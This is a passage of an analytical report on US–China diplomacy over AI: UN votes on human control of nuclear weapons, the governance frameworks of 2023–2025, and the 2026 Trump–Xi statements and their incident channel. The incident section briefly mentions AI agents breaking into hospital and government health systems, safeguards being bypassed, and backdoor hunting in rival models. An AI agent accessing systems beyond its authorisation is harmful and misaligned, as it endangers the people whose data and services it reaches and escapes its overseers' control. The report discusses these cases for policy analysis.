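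The United States explained its vote briefly. In their joint explanation, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and then restated their own policy. The separate explanation in the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) does not discuss the resolution and refers readers to the joint one.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the vote with President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI. He points to a second resolution on military AI, which the United States opposed because it might lead to a "global governance regime". That is good evidence about the second resolution but explains less about the nuclear one, resolution 80/23. Britain and France also voted against 80/23, but neither was among the five states that voted against the second resolution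 in committee. They seem to have objected to something specific to nuclear command. All three governments may have disliked non-nuclear states telling them how to run it, although they did not give this as a reason.

China's reasons are harder to establish. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists China among the states that explained their vote. RSIS reports that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states, but those states gave different reasons. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text omitted the benefits of AI, while Russia thought it premature to discuss the matter in the General Assembly before the nuclear powers had discussed it themselves. China may have shared either view or both. By abstaining, it avoided voting against a text that cited its president's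 affirmation.

Some states without nuclear weapons also had doubts. Japan abstained and asked for a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but said the text did not account for what is specific to human control over nuclear weapons. Egypt also voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in an effort to win over nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back".

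The Swiss objection also applies to the Lima declarations, which do not define human control. The General Assembly resolution extended the demand for human control to many more systems but did not define the term either. RSIS lists the definition among the open questions, along with what qualifies as oversight and how to ensure accountability when states disclose so little.

The votes don't show that either country wants to automate its nuclear forces. The United States voted against the Assembly's demand while repeating a commitment almost as broad, so it evidently distinguishes between stating its own policy and accepting outside demands about that policy. The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for 2026, which would expose the nuclear states to further questions. The vote on that agenda paragraph was 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

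### What an outsider could observe

The treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles illustrates Sullivan's point that weapons are easier to check than algorithms. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, explain that the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors used a detector to tell them apart by their neutron emissions. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are studying the inner workings of neural networks to learn how they reach their outputs, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

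A government could also breach the Lima sentence without installing any new equipment. Suppose two command posts have the same antennas, screens and crews, but the software in one waits for an officer to confirm an order, while the software in the other proceeds unless an officer objects within thirty seconds. They would look identical in satellite images, and a programmer could turn one into the other in an afternoon. Even if one government showed its code to the other, the other could not be sure that the same code would be running the next day. The inspection would also reveal a good deal about how to attack the system, which is reason enough for either government to refuse.

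Outsiders can still gather indirect evidence from published doctrine, budgets, testimony and exercises, though this evidence is much richer for the United States than for China. General Cotton's Senate testimony is public, and the US Government Accountability Office has published recommendations on the network into which the Pentagon wants to integrate NC3. The Defense Intelligence Agency report that CEPA cites described "reduced transparency" around China's nuclear programme, and its pages on the Chinese deterrent did not mention AI. If each government tried to monitor the other, China would have far more evidence to work with, unless secret intelligence made up the difference.

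On the broad reading, a government might not know whether it was complying. Shanahan thinks the indirect use of AI in systems close to the nuclear ones is "all but certain", and that leaders may be unaware of its effect on their view of a crisis. He adds that the mere perception that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing. Disproving an unfounded suspicion would be as hard as detecting a real breach.

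The narrow reading is slightly easier to monitor, because a fully automatic launch system would need testing and many engineers and officers would know about it. One of them might talk, or a foreign intelligence service might find out. But a rival that found no evidence of a breach still couldn't confirm that there wasn't one.

### A costless sentence or a shared norm

On the narrow question of who decides to use nuclear weapons, the two governments would very probably have acted the same way without the statement. The United States had made a broader promise two years earlier, so it gave up no option that its own policy left open. Ten months after Sullivan played down any imminent risk in Lima, Shanahan still saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with the plans he quotes in the same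 article to use AI to speed up decisions, unless "directly" has a narrow meaning. But those plans concern AI support for decisions that humans would still make.

China's case is less certain, because its earlier policy on AI and nuclear command is not public. Chinese officers may have been considering some automatic function, and the sentence may have helped those who opposed it. Nothing published supports this, and China had its own reasons to keep people in charge of its missiles.

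Defenders of the sentence reply that a norm is most useful if it is established before anyone wants to break it. Shanahan calls the Lima agreement an important beginning and expects that, without agreements or established norms, states will become more likely to bring AI into nuclear decisions. A future leader who feared a surprise attack might find automatic retaliation attractive. If both governments had already rejected it in the same words, officials who opposed it could cite their own government's position, and foreign governments could object without first having to argue that the principle existed.

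Resolution 80/23 gives this argument some support. Within thirteen months, 118 states had voted for a text that treated the Lima sentence as a model for others. Four of the five recognized nuclear powers opposed it, which RSIS sees as a sign that even non-binding resolutions can create expectations those powers want to guard against.

But the same votes limit what the norm can include. The United States and China accept that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have not jointly accepted anything about the warnings, options and communications that the decision depends on. Geopolitechs reported that neither country joined the declaration on military AI at A Coruña. The norm is therefore strongest against fully automatic launch, which neither government was planning, and weakest in early warning and decision support, where the American armed forces already intend to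 use AI.

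## American and Chinese frameworks for AI governance, 2023–2025

Between 2023 and 2025 the American and Chinese governments published three pairs of texts on how states should govern AI. The texts in each pair appeared within months or days of each other and share many words, but none of the pairs is a mirrored declaration. The two governments negotiated the Lima sentence together, whereas each framework began as a draft by one government, which chose the subject, audience and demands. Texts written this way can appear in the same week and have little in common, because the second government may be competing with the first.

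### The two texts of 2023

The American text is the State Department's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, released in February 2023. No other country publicly signed that version, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank. In November the department issued a revised version without the provisions on nuclear weapons. China is not among its endorsers, which numbered 54 by the following March, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary.

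The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is not legally binding. Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce it with a commentary in a paper of the same title. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration. Its ten measures cover all military AI, from weapons to payroll software. Under these measures, armed forces should take steps such as legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, and test systems throughout their working lives. They should also train users not to trust the systems too readily, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways.

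Under the declaration, armed forces should also be able to audit how their AI was developed, but Steene and Jenks explain that this applies only to a state's own defence personnel. Endorsing states promise the rest of the world only "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. Even if China had endorsed the declaration, neither country would have gained a way to check the other's compliance.

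Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment in infrastructure abroad (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General (China's Permanent Mission to the UN, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

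The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in general, but most of it concerns relations between stronger and weaker countries. It says that suppliers of AI should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, that nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's affairs, and that all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their social system. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text does not name the United States, which was by then restricting China's access to advanced chips. The initiative supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Its one sentence on military AI calls for a "prudent and responsible attitude", a call that later reappeared in Lima.

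Human control appears in both texts, but with different meanings. The American declaration calls for armed forces to use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", while the Chinese initiative says organizations that research and develop AI should ensure that it "always remains under human control". A commander who activates a weapon that then chooses its own targets might satisfy the American wording if someone in the chain of command answers for the result, but it is less clear that the weapon's developer would satisfy the Chinese wording.

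### Two General Assembly resolutions

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI at the United Nations and co-sponsored the other's, as both governments later noted in their Lima readouts. The General Assembly adopted the American resolution, 78/265, on 21 March and the Chinese one, 78/311, on 1 July, both without a vote. Neither is binding. The American resolution had 123 co-sponsors, including China, and the Chinese one had over 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Bloomberg (2024) reported that the United States co-sponsored the Chinese one.

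The American text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), encourages states to promote the testing of AI systems before deployment. Users and outside parties should be able to report faults and incidents, and labels should identify AI-generated content where feasible. States should promote human oversight, for example by having a person review automated decisions, and should stop using systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. A long paragraph on developing countries calls for training, funding and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", a condition that leaves the technology's owner free to refuse.

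The Chinese text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is almost entirely about developing countries. It encourages richer states to provide technical assistance, training courses and joint research laboratories, and to transfer technology, again on mutually agreed terms. It has no provision on testing before deployment or on human review of automated decisions. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, called the two resolutions complementary, the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity-building, which is a fair description of their contents. Both exclude military AI, so the negotiators in Lima could not draw on either for wording on nuclear weapons.

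The resolutions differ on the role of the UN, but less than Chinese accounts suggested. In the American text, the UN system "uniquely contributes" to reaching a global consensus on AI. In the Chinese text, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in "international development cooperation". Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website, reported that the resolution supported a central role in "international cooperation", omitting the word "development", which makes the role sound much larger. The United States could co-sponsor the actual text without accepting the UN as the main authority on AI.

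### "Safe, secure and trustworthy" in both resolutions

The American and Chinese resolutions share their central phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", and most of its definition. Both apply it to the whole life of an AI system, in an identical list of eleven stages from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". Both describe such systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, and as fully respecting human rights and international law. The Chinese drafters evidently started from the American definition, since their text also reaffirms the American resolution by name.

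The American definition lists three more qualities: privacy preserving, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. The Chinese definition omits these terms and refers instead to "artificial intelligence for good for all" and to a people-centred and "development-oriented" information society, which covers development but not privacy.

The omission looks significant because the two countries do differ on privacy. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, where the overlap was weak. However, China had co-sponsored the American definition three months earlier, and its own 2023 initiative calls for laws that ensure personal privacy, so the omission does not mean that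 China rejects privacy as part of trustworthy AI. The drafters may have left a difficult subject out of a text about training and infrastructure.

The American and Chinese resolutions differ more in how they use the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" than in how they define it. The American resolution uses it mainly as a standard that systems should meet, although the Assembly also wants poorer countries to have access to them, while the Chinese resolution mostly uses it to describe the systems to which countries should have access. If a Chinese company offered a diagnostic system to a hospital in Zambia, which was among the first sponsors of both resolutions, Zambian officials could cite the American text to ask whether anyone tested the system before sale, where doctors can report its mistakes and whether a patient can have a person review its decision. They could cite the Chinese text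 to ask foreign governments for staff training and shared technology.

China also borrowed the American resolution's phrase "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". In the American text, the Assembly recognizes, in a paragraph about the private sector, that governments, companies and researchers need to collaborate more to provide such an environment. In the Chinese text, it calls on "the international community" to provide it. On the day of the vote, Fu criticized a ten-day-old US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips, saying that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. The United States had co-sponsored both resolutions but evidently did not think investment restrictions breached either version of the phrase.

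### The action plans of July 2025

The Trump administration released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 (Ford, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025). Three days later, Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference (American National Standards Institute, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance*, 2025). The plans have similar titles, but the American plan is a list of instructions to US agencies, whereas the Chinese plan is an appeal to governments, companies and international organizations worldwide.

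The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration wants to export American AI to allies and partners, have them adopt American export controls, and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, allies should not "backfill", which means selling adversaries what American companies may not. If they do, the United States should consider secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. American agencies should also explore ways to verify where advanced chips are, to keep them out of countries of concern.

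The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks for nearly the opposite. It calls on countries to reduce technology barriers, share data and open-source software, and build computing infrastructure, especially in poorer countries, with the UN as the main channel. It supports a new UN scientific panel on AI and a new UN dialogue on global AI governance. China also proposed a world AI cooperation organization at the conference, but the plan does not mention it or explain how it would share work with the UN bodies.

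Both plans encourage open-source AI and call for more testing. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is to evaluate the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. It is also to look for hidden vulnerabilities in adversaries' systems, so some of the testing is directed at China. China proposes platforms on which countries would recognize each other's safety assessments. It also wants to share information about AI safety risks and develop emergency responses to them, while the American plan has a section on the federal government's capacity to respond to AI incidents. Neither government proposed doing this work specifically with the other, although they announced a channel for AI incidents fourteen months later.

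The United States continued to accept some multilateral texts after its plan came out. In November 2025 the leaders of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum to which both countries belong, issued a five-year AI initiative. The opening lines of APEC (2025) emphasize innovation, productivity and prosperity, which suited the administration's priorities. A month later the United States voted against the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command. In 2026 it agreed to bilateral AI talks with China, whose influence it had planned to counter.

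### Summit texts since Bletchley

Other governments have hosted five AI summits at which the United States and China each had to decide whether to accept a text that neither had drafted alone. The first text is the only one that both countries accepted.

| Text | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Risks of advanced AI | Accepted | Accepted |
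| Seoul AI summit statement, May 2024 | AI safety | Accepted | Declined |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Military AI, including nuclear use | Accepted | Declined |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Accepted |
| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | Military AI | Declined | Declined |

According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the signatories at Bletchley Park in England acknowledged risks to human rights, privacy and fairness, and the possibility of catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. Six months later, China did not join the governments' statement in Seoul, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined separate company pledges. The second Seoul summit, in September, produced a non-binding text, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

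By the time of the Paris summit, Trump had replaced Biden, and Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could paralyse AI development. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, took his remarks as a sign that the new administration might move away from multilateral governance.

A government that declines a text may still agree with much of it. China accepted a narrower nuclear clause in Lima after declining the one in Seoul, and the Trump administration did not join the declaration at A Coruña after restating the American position on human control at the UN. Both governments seem more willing to state a position in words they negotiated themselves than to join a text that many others shaped. This favours bilateral statements, but it leaves third countries little say over their content.

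### Provisions compared

The table sorts the main provisions by how far the two governments agree. A provision is shared in substance if both governments want states to do roughly the same thing. It is shared in words if the language is similar but the demands differ.

| Provision | American texts | Chinese texts | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Military AI stays within a human chain of command; people can review automated decisions | Developers keep AI under human control | Shared in words |
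| Safety testing | Tests before deployment and throughout military use; government evaluation of advanced models | Testing and assessment according to levels of risk | Shared in substance |
| Military use | Ten measures, including senior oversight and the ability to switch systems off | A "prudent and responsible" attitude, with no measures listed | Shared in words |
| Access for developing countries | 2024: training, funding and technology on agreed terms; 2025: exports to allies and partners | 2024: the same, at greater length; 2025: joint laboratories and infrastructure | Shared in substance in 2024, less so since |
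| Export controls | Stricter enforcement, new controls and pressure on allies to follow | Opposition to technology barriers and unilateral measures | Opposed |
| UN role | 2024: a contributor to consensus; 2025: countering Chinese influence in governance bodies | The main channel for governing AI | Opposed |

The two governments agree most clearly on safety testing, but not on what to test for or whose results to accept. A Chinese official could support testing in principle and still refuse to show a Chinese model to an American agency looking for backdoors. None of the American or Chinese texts in the table deals with the decision to use nuclear weapons, so their human control provisions do not show agreement on the Lima sentence.

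Camp and Bachman trace the disputes to competition between the two countries' AI industries and to disagreement over the UN's role and the values governance should reflect. The disagreement over the UN is partly about votes, because developing countries are a majority in the General Assembly, where China presents itself as their advocate. A body that gave every state an equal voice would therefore probably suit Beijing better than Washington.

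### Competition for third countries or a common minimum

The frameworks can be read as bids for the support of other states. Bloomberg called the Chinese resolution of July 2024 "largely symbolic" and the latest move in a tug of war with Washington. The original lists of sponsors support this reading. Fifty-five states sponsored the American draft and 28 sponsored the Chinese one, but only four (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) sponsored both. Most American allies sponsored the American draft, while Cuba, Iran and Venezuela sponsored the Chinese one.

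The same motive appears in the other pairs. CNAS argued that the United States needed someone "in its camp" to lead on AI, and judged the revised military declaration a success because more than 50 countries had signed it. China launched its initiative before Belt and Road partners. Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University told the state-run Global Times that continued competition between major powers might widen the gap with smaller nations, and presented the Chinese resolution as a response to that gap. By July 2025 the White House was openly seeking "an enduring global alliance" built on American technology.

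On the other reading, the frameworks leave a common minimum that the two governments can use in negotiations. By the time of adoption, the sponsors of the two resolutions overlapped far more. The UN has 193 members, so with 123 co-sponsors for one resolution and more than 140 for the other, at least 70 states must have sponsored both. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News described the United States and China as rivals that had been "cooperating on these first important international steps". The study by Siddiqui and colleagues also supports this reading, because it found shared concerns about transparency and reliability even though it excluded international declarations.

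That study is limited as evidence about diplomacy. It used documents collected in April 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of its main American sources. It also included company papers and did not formally measure how consistently passages were classified. Two governments may worry about unreliable AI for the same reasons and still be unwilling to make commitments to each other about it.

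The Lima texts are a more direct test of whether the frameworks share a common minimum, because the two governments later wrote them together. They provide some evidence that the frameworks do. The principle of AI "for good for all" appears in the Chinese resolution of July 2024 and, almost word for word, in both governments' accounts of Lima four months later. The phrase on military AI from China's 2023 initiative also reappeared there. But these phrases are among the vaguest in the frameworks, and the Lima texts did not include the specific provisions, such as testing before deployment, reporting incidents and being able to switch off a military system.

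The two readings are compatible, and competition probably helped to produce the common wording. Both governments were seeking poor countries' support, and a resolution promising those countries training and technology is awkward to oppose. Each therefore had a reason to co-sponsor its rival's text even if it expected to do nothing differently. For the same reason, co-sponsorship is weak evidence of what either would accept in a bilateral agreement that imposed burdens. Competition explains the export controls and the dispute over the UN better than a common minimum does. Testing and incident reporting are more promising subjects for a bilateral text, because both governments already want them at home and could discuss them without abandoning their positions on chips.

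## The Trump–Xi statements on AI in 2026

Trump and Xi held the first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The White House's account, *Fact Sheet: President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations with China* (2025), lists trade concessions, from soybean purchases to the suspension of Chinese export controls on rare earths, and does not mention AI. Its account of the Beijing summit in May 2026, *Fact Sheet: President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), also omits AI, and its only nuclear passages concern Iran and North Korea. A mirrored declaration needs a statement from both governments, so neither meeting renewed the Lima sentence in that form, whatever China published.

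AI came up in Beijing, and Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. The White House dated its fact sheet 17 May, and two days later the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun announced the agreement to hold government talks. A report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, describes this as confirming what Bessent had said. Guo's quoted remarks confirm the talks but do not mention a protocol.

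Diplomats led the Chinese side in Geneva. By 2026, however, the two countries' trade negotiators were handling most of the coordination on AI, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Reuters. The analysis attributes this to the trade teams' frequent and fairly stable contact, and predicts that the dialogue will lean towards trade issues such as export controls. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng to create the dialogue, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint.

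### The September texts side by side

The American and Chinese statements on AI from the Washington summit matched more closely than any since Lima. The White House released its fact sheet late on 25 September, Washington time, and Xinhua published China's list of eight outcomes the next day. The table compares that list with the American wording that The Korea Times quotes or reports.

| Point | White House | Chinese list in Xinhua |
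|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
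| Term for the technology | the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | nothing |

The two passages are almost identical apart from the name of the technology, and the points come in the same order. As at Lima, the negotiators probably worked from a common draft.

The difference between "by" and "in" may be accidental, but it has caused some confusion. A Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik translated the American phrase as "before November", which would contradict the Chinese list. The Korea Times took the phrase to refer to the Shenzhen summit in November, which fits both versions. "Next" is also odd, since neither passage identifies a previous exchange. It could mean the exchange after the Geneva talks of 2024 or after the preparatory meetings before the summit. *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, a report in the Turkish newspaper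 Yeni Şafak, however, calls the November talks "inaugural".

The two governments did not agree on the name. Trump was more cautious than his own fact sheet when he wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. Mint reported that the Chinese foreign ministry, in the statement that it "respects the US side's wording", added that all parties could hold discussions and "seek consensus", which suggests that there was no consensus yet. On 28 September Guo was still referring to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The next day Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced in *Fact Sheet: President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The disagreement does not change what the dialogue is about, because the American government uses the new term for the same technology.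 It would matter if the two governments tried to write a joint text, since they would have to choose one name or print two versions.

Sputnik reports that, in the talks on 24 September, Xi proposed that the two sides jointly guard against the misuse of AI and said that humans must keep control of the technology. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the countries should maintain their dialogue and strengthen cooperation. Three days later, Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) carried foreign minister Wang Yi's account, which said the two heads of state had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Wang's account thus presents Xi's proposal as a joint agreement, though it appears neither in China's own list nor in the American lines on AI that The Korea Times quotes.

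The Chinese list also omits Xi's remark about human control. It does not mention the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the September texts did not renew the paired statements from Lima.

Two governments can agree on wording without agreeing on its meaning, as one phrase elsewhere in the documents shows. In May the White House described the desired relationship as one of "fairness and reciprocity", and Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it. By September both texts had the longer formula "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang then explained that respect included respecting the other side's "core interests and major concerns", which in Chinese usage include Taiwan. The American document does not mention Taiwan, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color in *China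 y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026).

### What the incident channel still lacks

Each text covers the agreement on an incident channel in one sentence. The White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted. Neither sentence names an office at either end of the channel. The Chinese list separately records that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so an accident with a military AI system might fall under either arrangement.

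If an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the company might discover the breach first, and the American government could not warn Beijing unless the company reported it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, therefore thinks both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, interviewed Triolo and cites similar recent cases, including an OpenAI agent that, according to Australia, breached a government health data portal.

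The two governments would then need a threshold. Triolo expects unauthorized access by an autonomous agent to be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in that harmed nobody could meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government would have reason to report its own accident before the other side mistook it for an attack, but little reason to report an attack it had ordered. Sisson thinks both leaders should quickly be told of any incident affecting nuclear command, which would require a channel from the technical staff to the presidents.

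A useful warning might also reveal how a company's model works or how someone got past its safeguards. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that whether it lasts depends on how the governments protect this information.

Bessent has said more about the content of the talks than either text. According to Yeni Şafak, he suggested they could cover responses to uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he described the channel as a way for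 either side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. More than six weeks after the summit, he still described the countries as establishing the channel. His list is the most specific description of the agenda, but it is an American expectation. In the Chinese list, Beijing commits only to exchanging views on risks and benefits.

### Shenzhen as a test of mirroring

The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the APEC summit. According to Xinhua's account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account attributes this appeal to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. The phrase had appeared in China's Global AI Governance Initiative three years earlier.

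Bessent gave a different account on CNBC the next day. He said both leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later in the interview said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

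These three formulations set different rules. Some ships have guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Shooting down a missile is a military decision, so the first formulation seems to require a person to take part. But it is probably not a "major military action", so the second would allow such a gun to fire without human involvement. The third requires human involvement only in launching an operation, so it would allow an officer to order an attack by a thousand drones and leave every later choice of target to software.

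Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the Lima sentence but requires a smaller human role in each. At Lima, the presidents saw a need for human "control", whereas a person can be "involved" in a decision by receiving a notification. Nobody has published a definition of "major".

It is unclear whether Beijing has confirmed this version or whether a written text exists. *The Epoch Times* asked the White House for further comment but had received no reply when it published *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

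Trump and Xi may well have discussed something like the agreement. Chinese officials had already called for human control of weapons in general terms, so Xi could have agreed to Bessent's words without changing known policy. Guo also confirmed Bessent's announcement of an AI dialogue in May, but only after several days and without mentioning the protocol. Bessent's record therefore supports his claim that the leaders talked about AI more than his account of what they agreed. He is also the treasury secretary, and his department does not command the forces the rule would cover.

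The Shenzhen statements are therefore not a mirrored declaration on military AI. The American statement is a minister's spoken summary, and the Chinese one is a call by one president on a broader subject. Both share the general idea that people should remain in charge. A later Chinese statement that both leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions would change this, as Guo's statement did for the dialogue in May.

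### Trump's "joint guardrails"

On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to implement some "joint guardrails", Frudd reported. He did not say what they were. In a Fox News interview after the summit, he had said, "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and promised to work with Xi on reasonable ones. He was not open to rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

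The guardrails could be the military rule that Bessent described, but the remark about value fits commercial regulation better, since requiring human involvement in military operations would be unlikely to destroy trillions of dollars. "Guardrails" may also be just a loose name for the dialogue and the incident channel. In any case, Trump's position had shifted somewhat since September, when, according to The Straits Times, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

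### The declaration with Russia

After the bilateral meeting, Trump and Xi met Russian president Vladimir Putin in the first meeting of the three countries' leaders, and they adopted a four-point "Declaration towards Peace". *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries each published a version, and that the versions differed mainly in the order of the leaders' and countries' names. Similarly, each party's copy of a treaty traditionally names that party first. The declaration is therefore a joint statement, even though the three governments published it separately.

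The declaration's fourth point begins with the statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". US President Ronald Reagan used this phrase in 1984, and it was repeated in a US–Soviet statement in 1985 and by the five recognized nuclear powers in 2022. The three countries then promise to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation, as quoted in Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace', Commit To Nuclear Risk Reduction*. The other points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from bodies such as the International Criminal Court.

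The declaration does not mention AI, as the Greek news site Newsbomb pointed out when it published a full translation. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the translated text contains neither that pledge nor the Lima sentence. The sentence on nuclear war can't replace a statement about who decides whether to use nuclear weapons, because a leader could sincerely believe that nobody can win a nuclear war and still build an automatic system to deter one.

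The omission casts some doubt on Bessent's claim. The two governments were able to agree on a text in Shenzhen, and if Trump and Xi had just agreed to keep humans in military decisions, the declaration was an obvious place to record it. Russia's opposition to similar language at the United Nations may explain the omission. But it would not have prevented a separate text by the United States and China, which had produced matching passages on AI only eight weeks earlier.

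The promised nuclear dialogue is vaguer than the one on AI. Gulf News notes that the declaration sets no deadline, negotiating format or commitment to a new treaty, whereas the September texts named a month. The three governments also want different things. New START expired in February 2026, and American officials want a replacement that includes China, according to Ozimek. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia and has long resisted such talks. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi instead called for preventing nuclear war, mechanisms to manage crises and, eventually, a world without nuclear weapons. He could support all of this without accepting a near-term limit on China's arsenal.

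### Rivalry alongside the statements

American policy on AI remained openly competitive throughout. The day after the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led by a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." Sputnik reported that Xi had told him two days earlier that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

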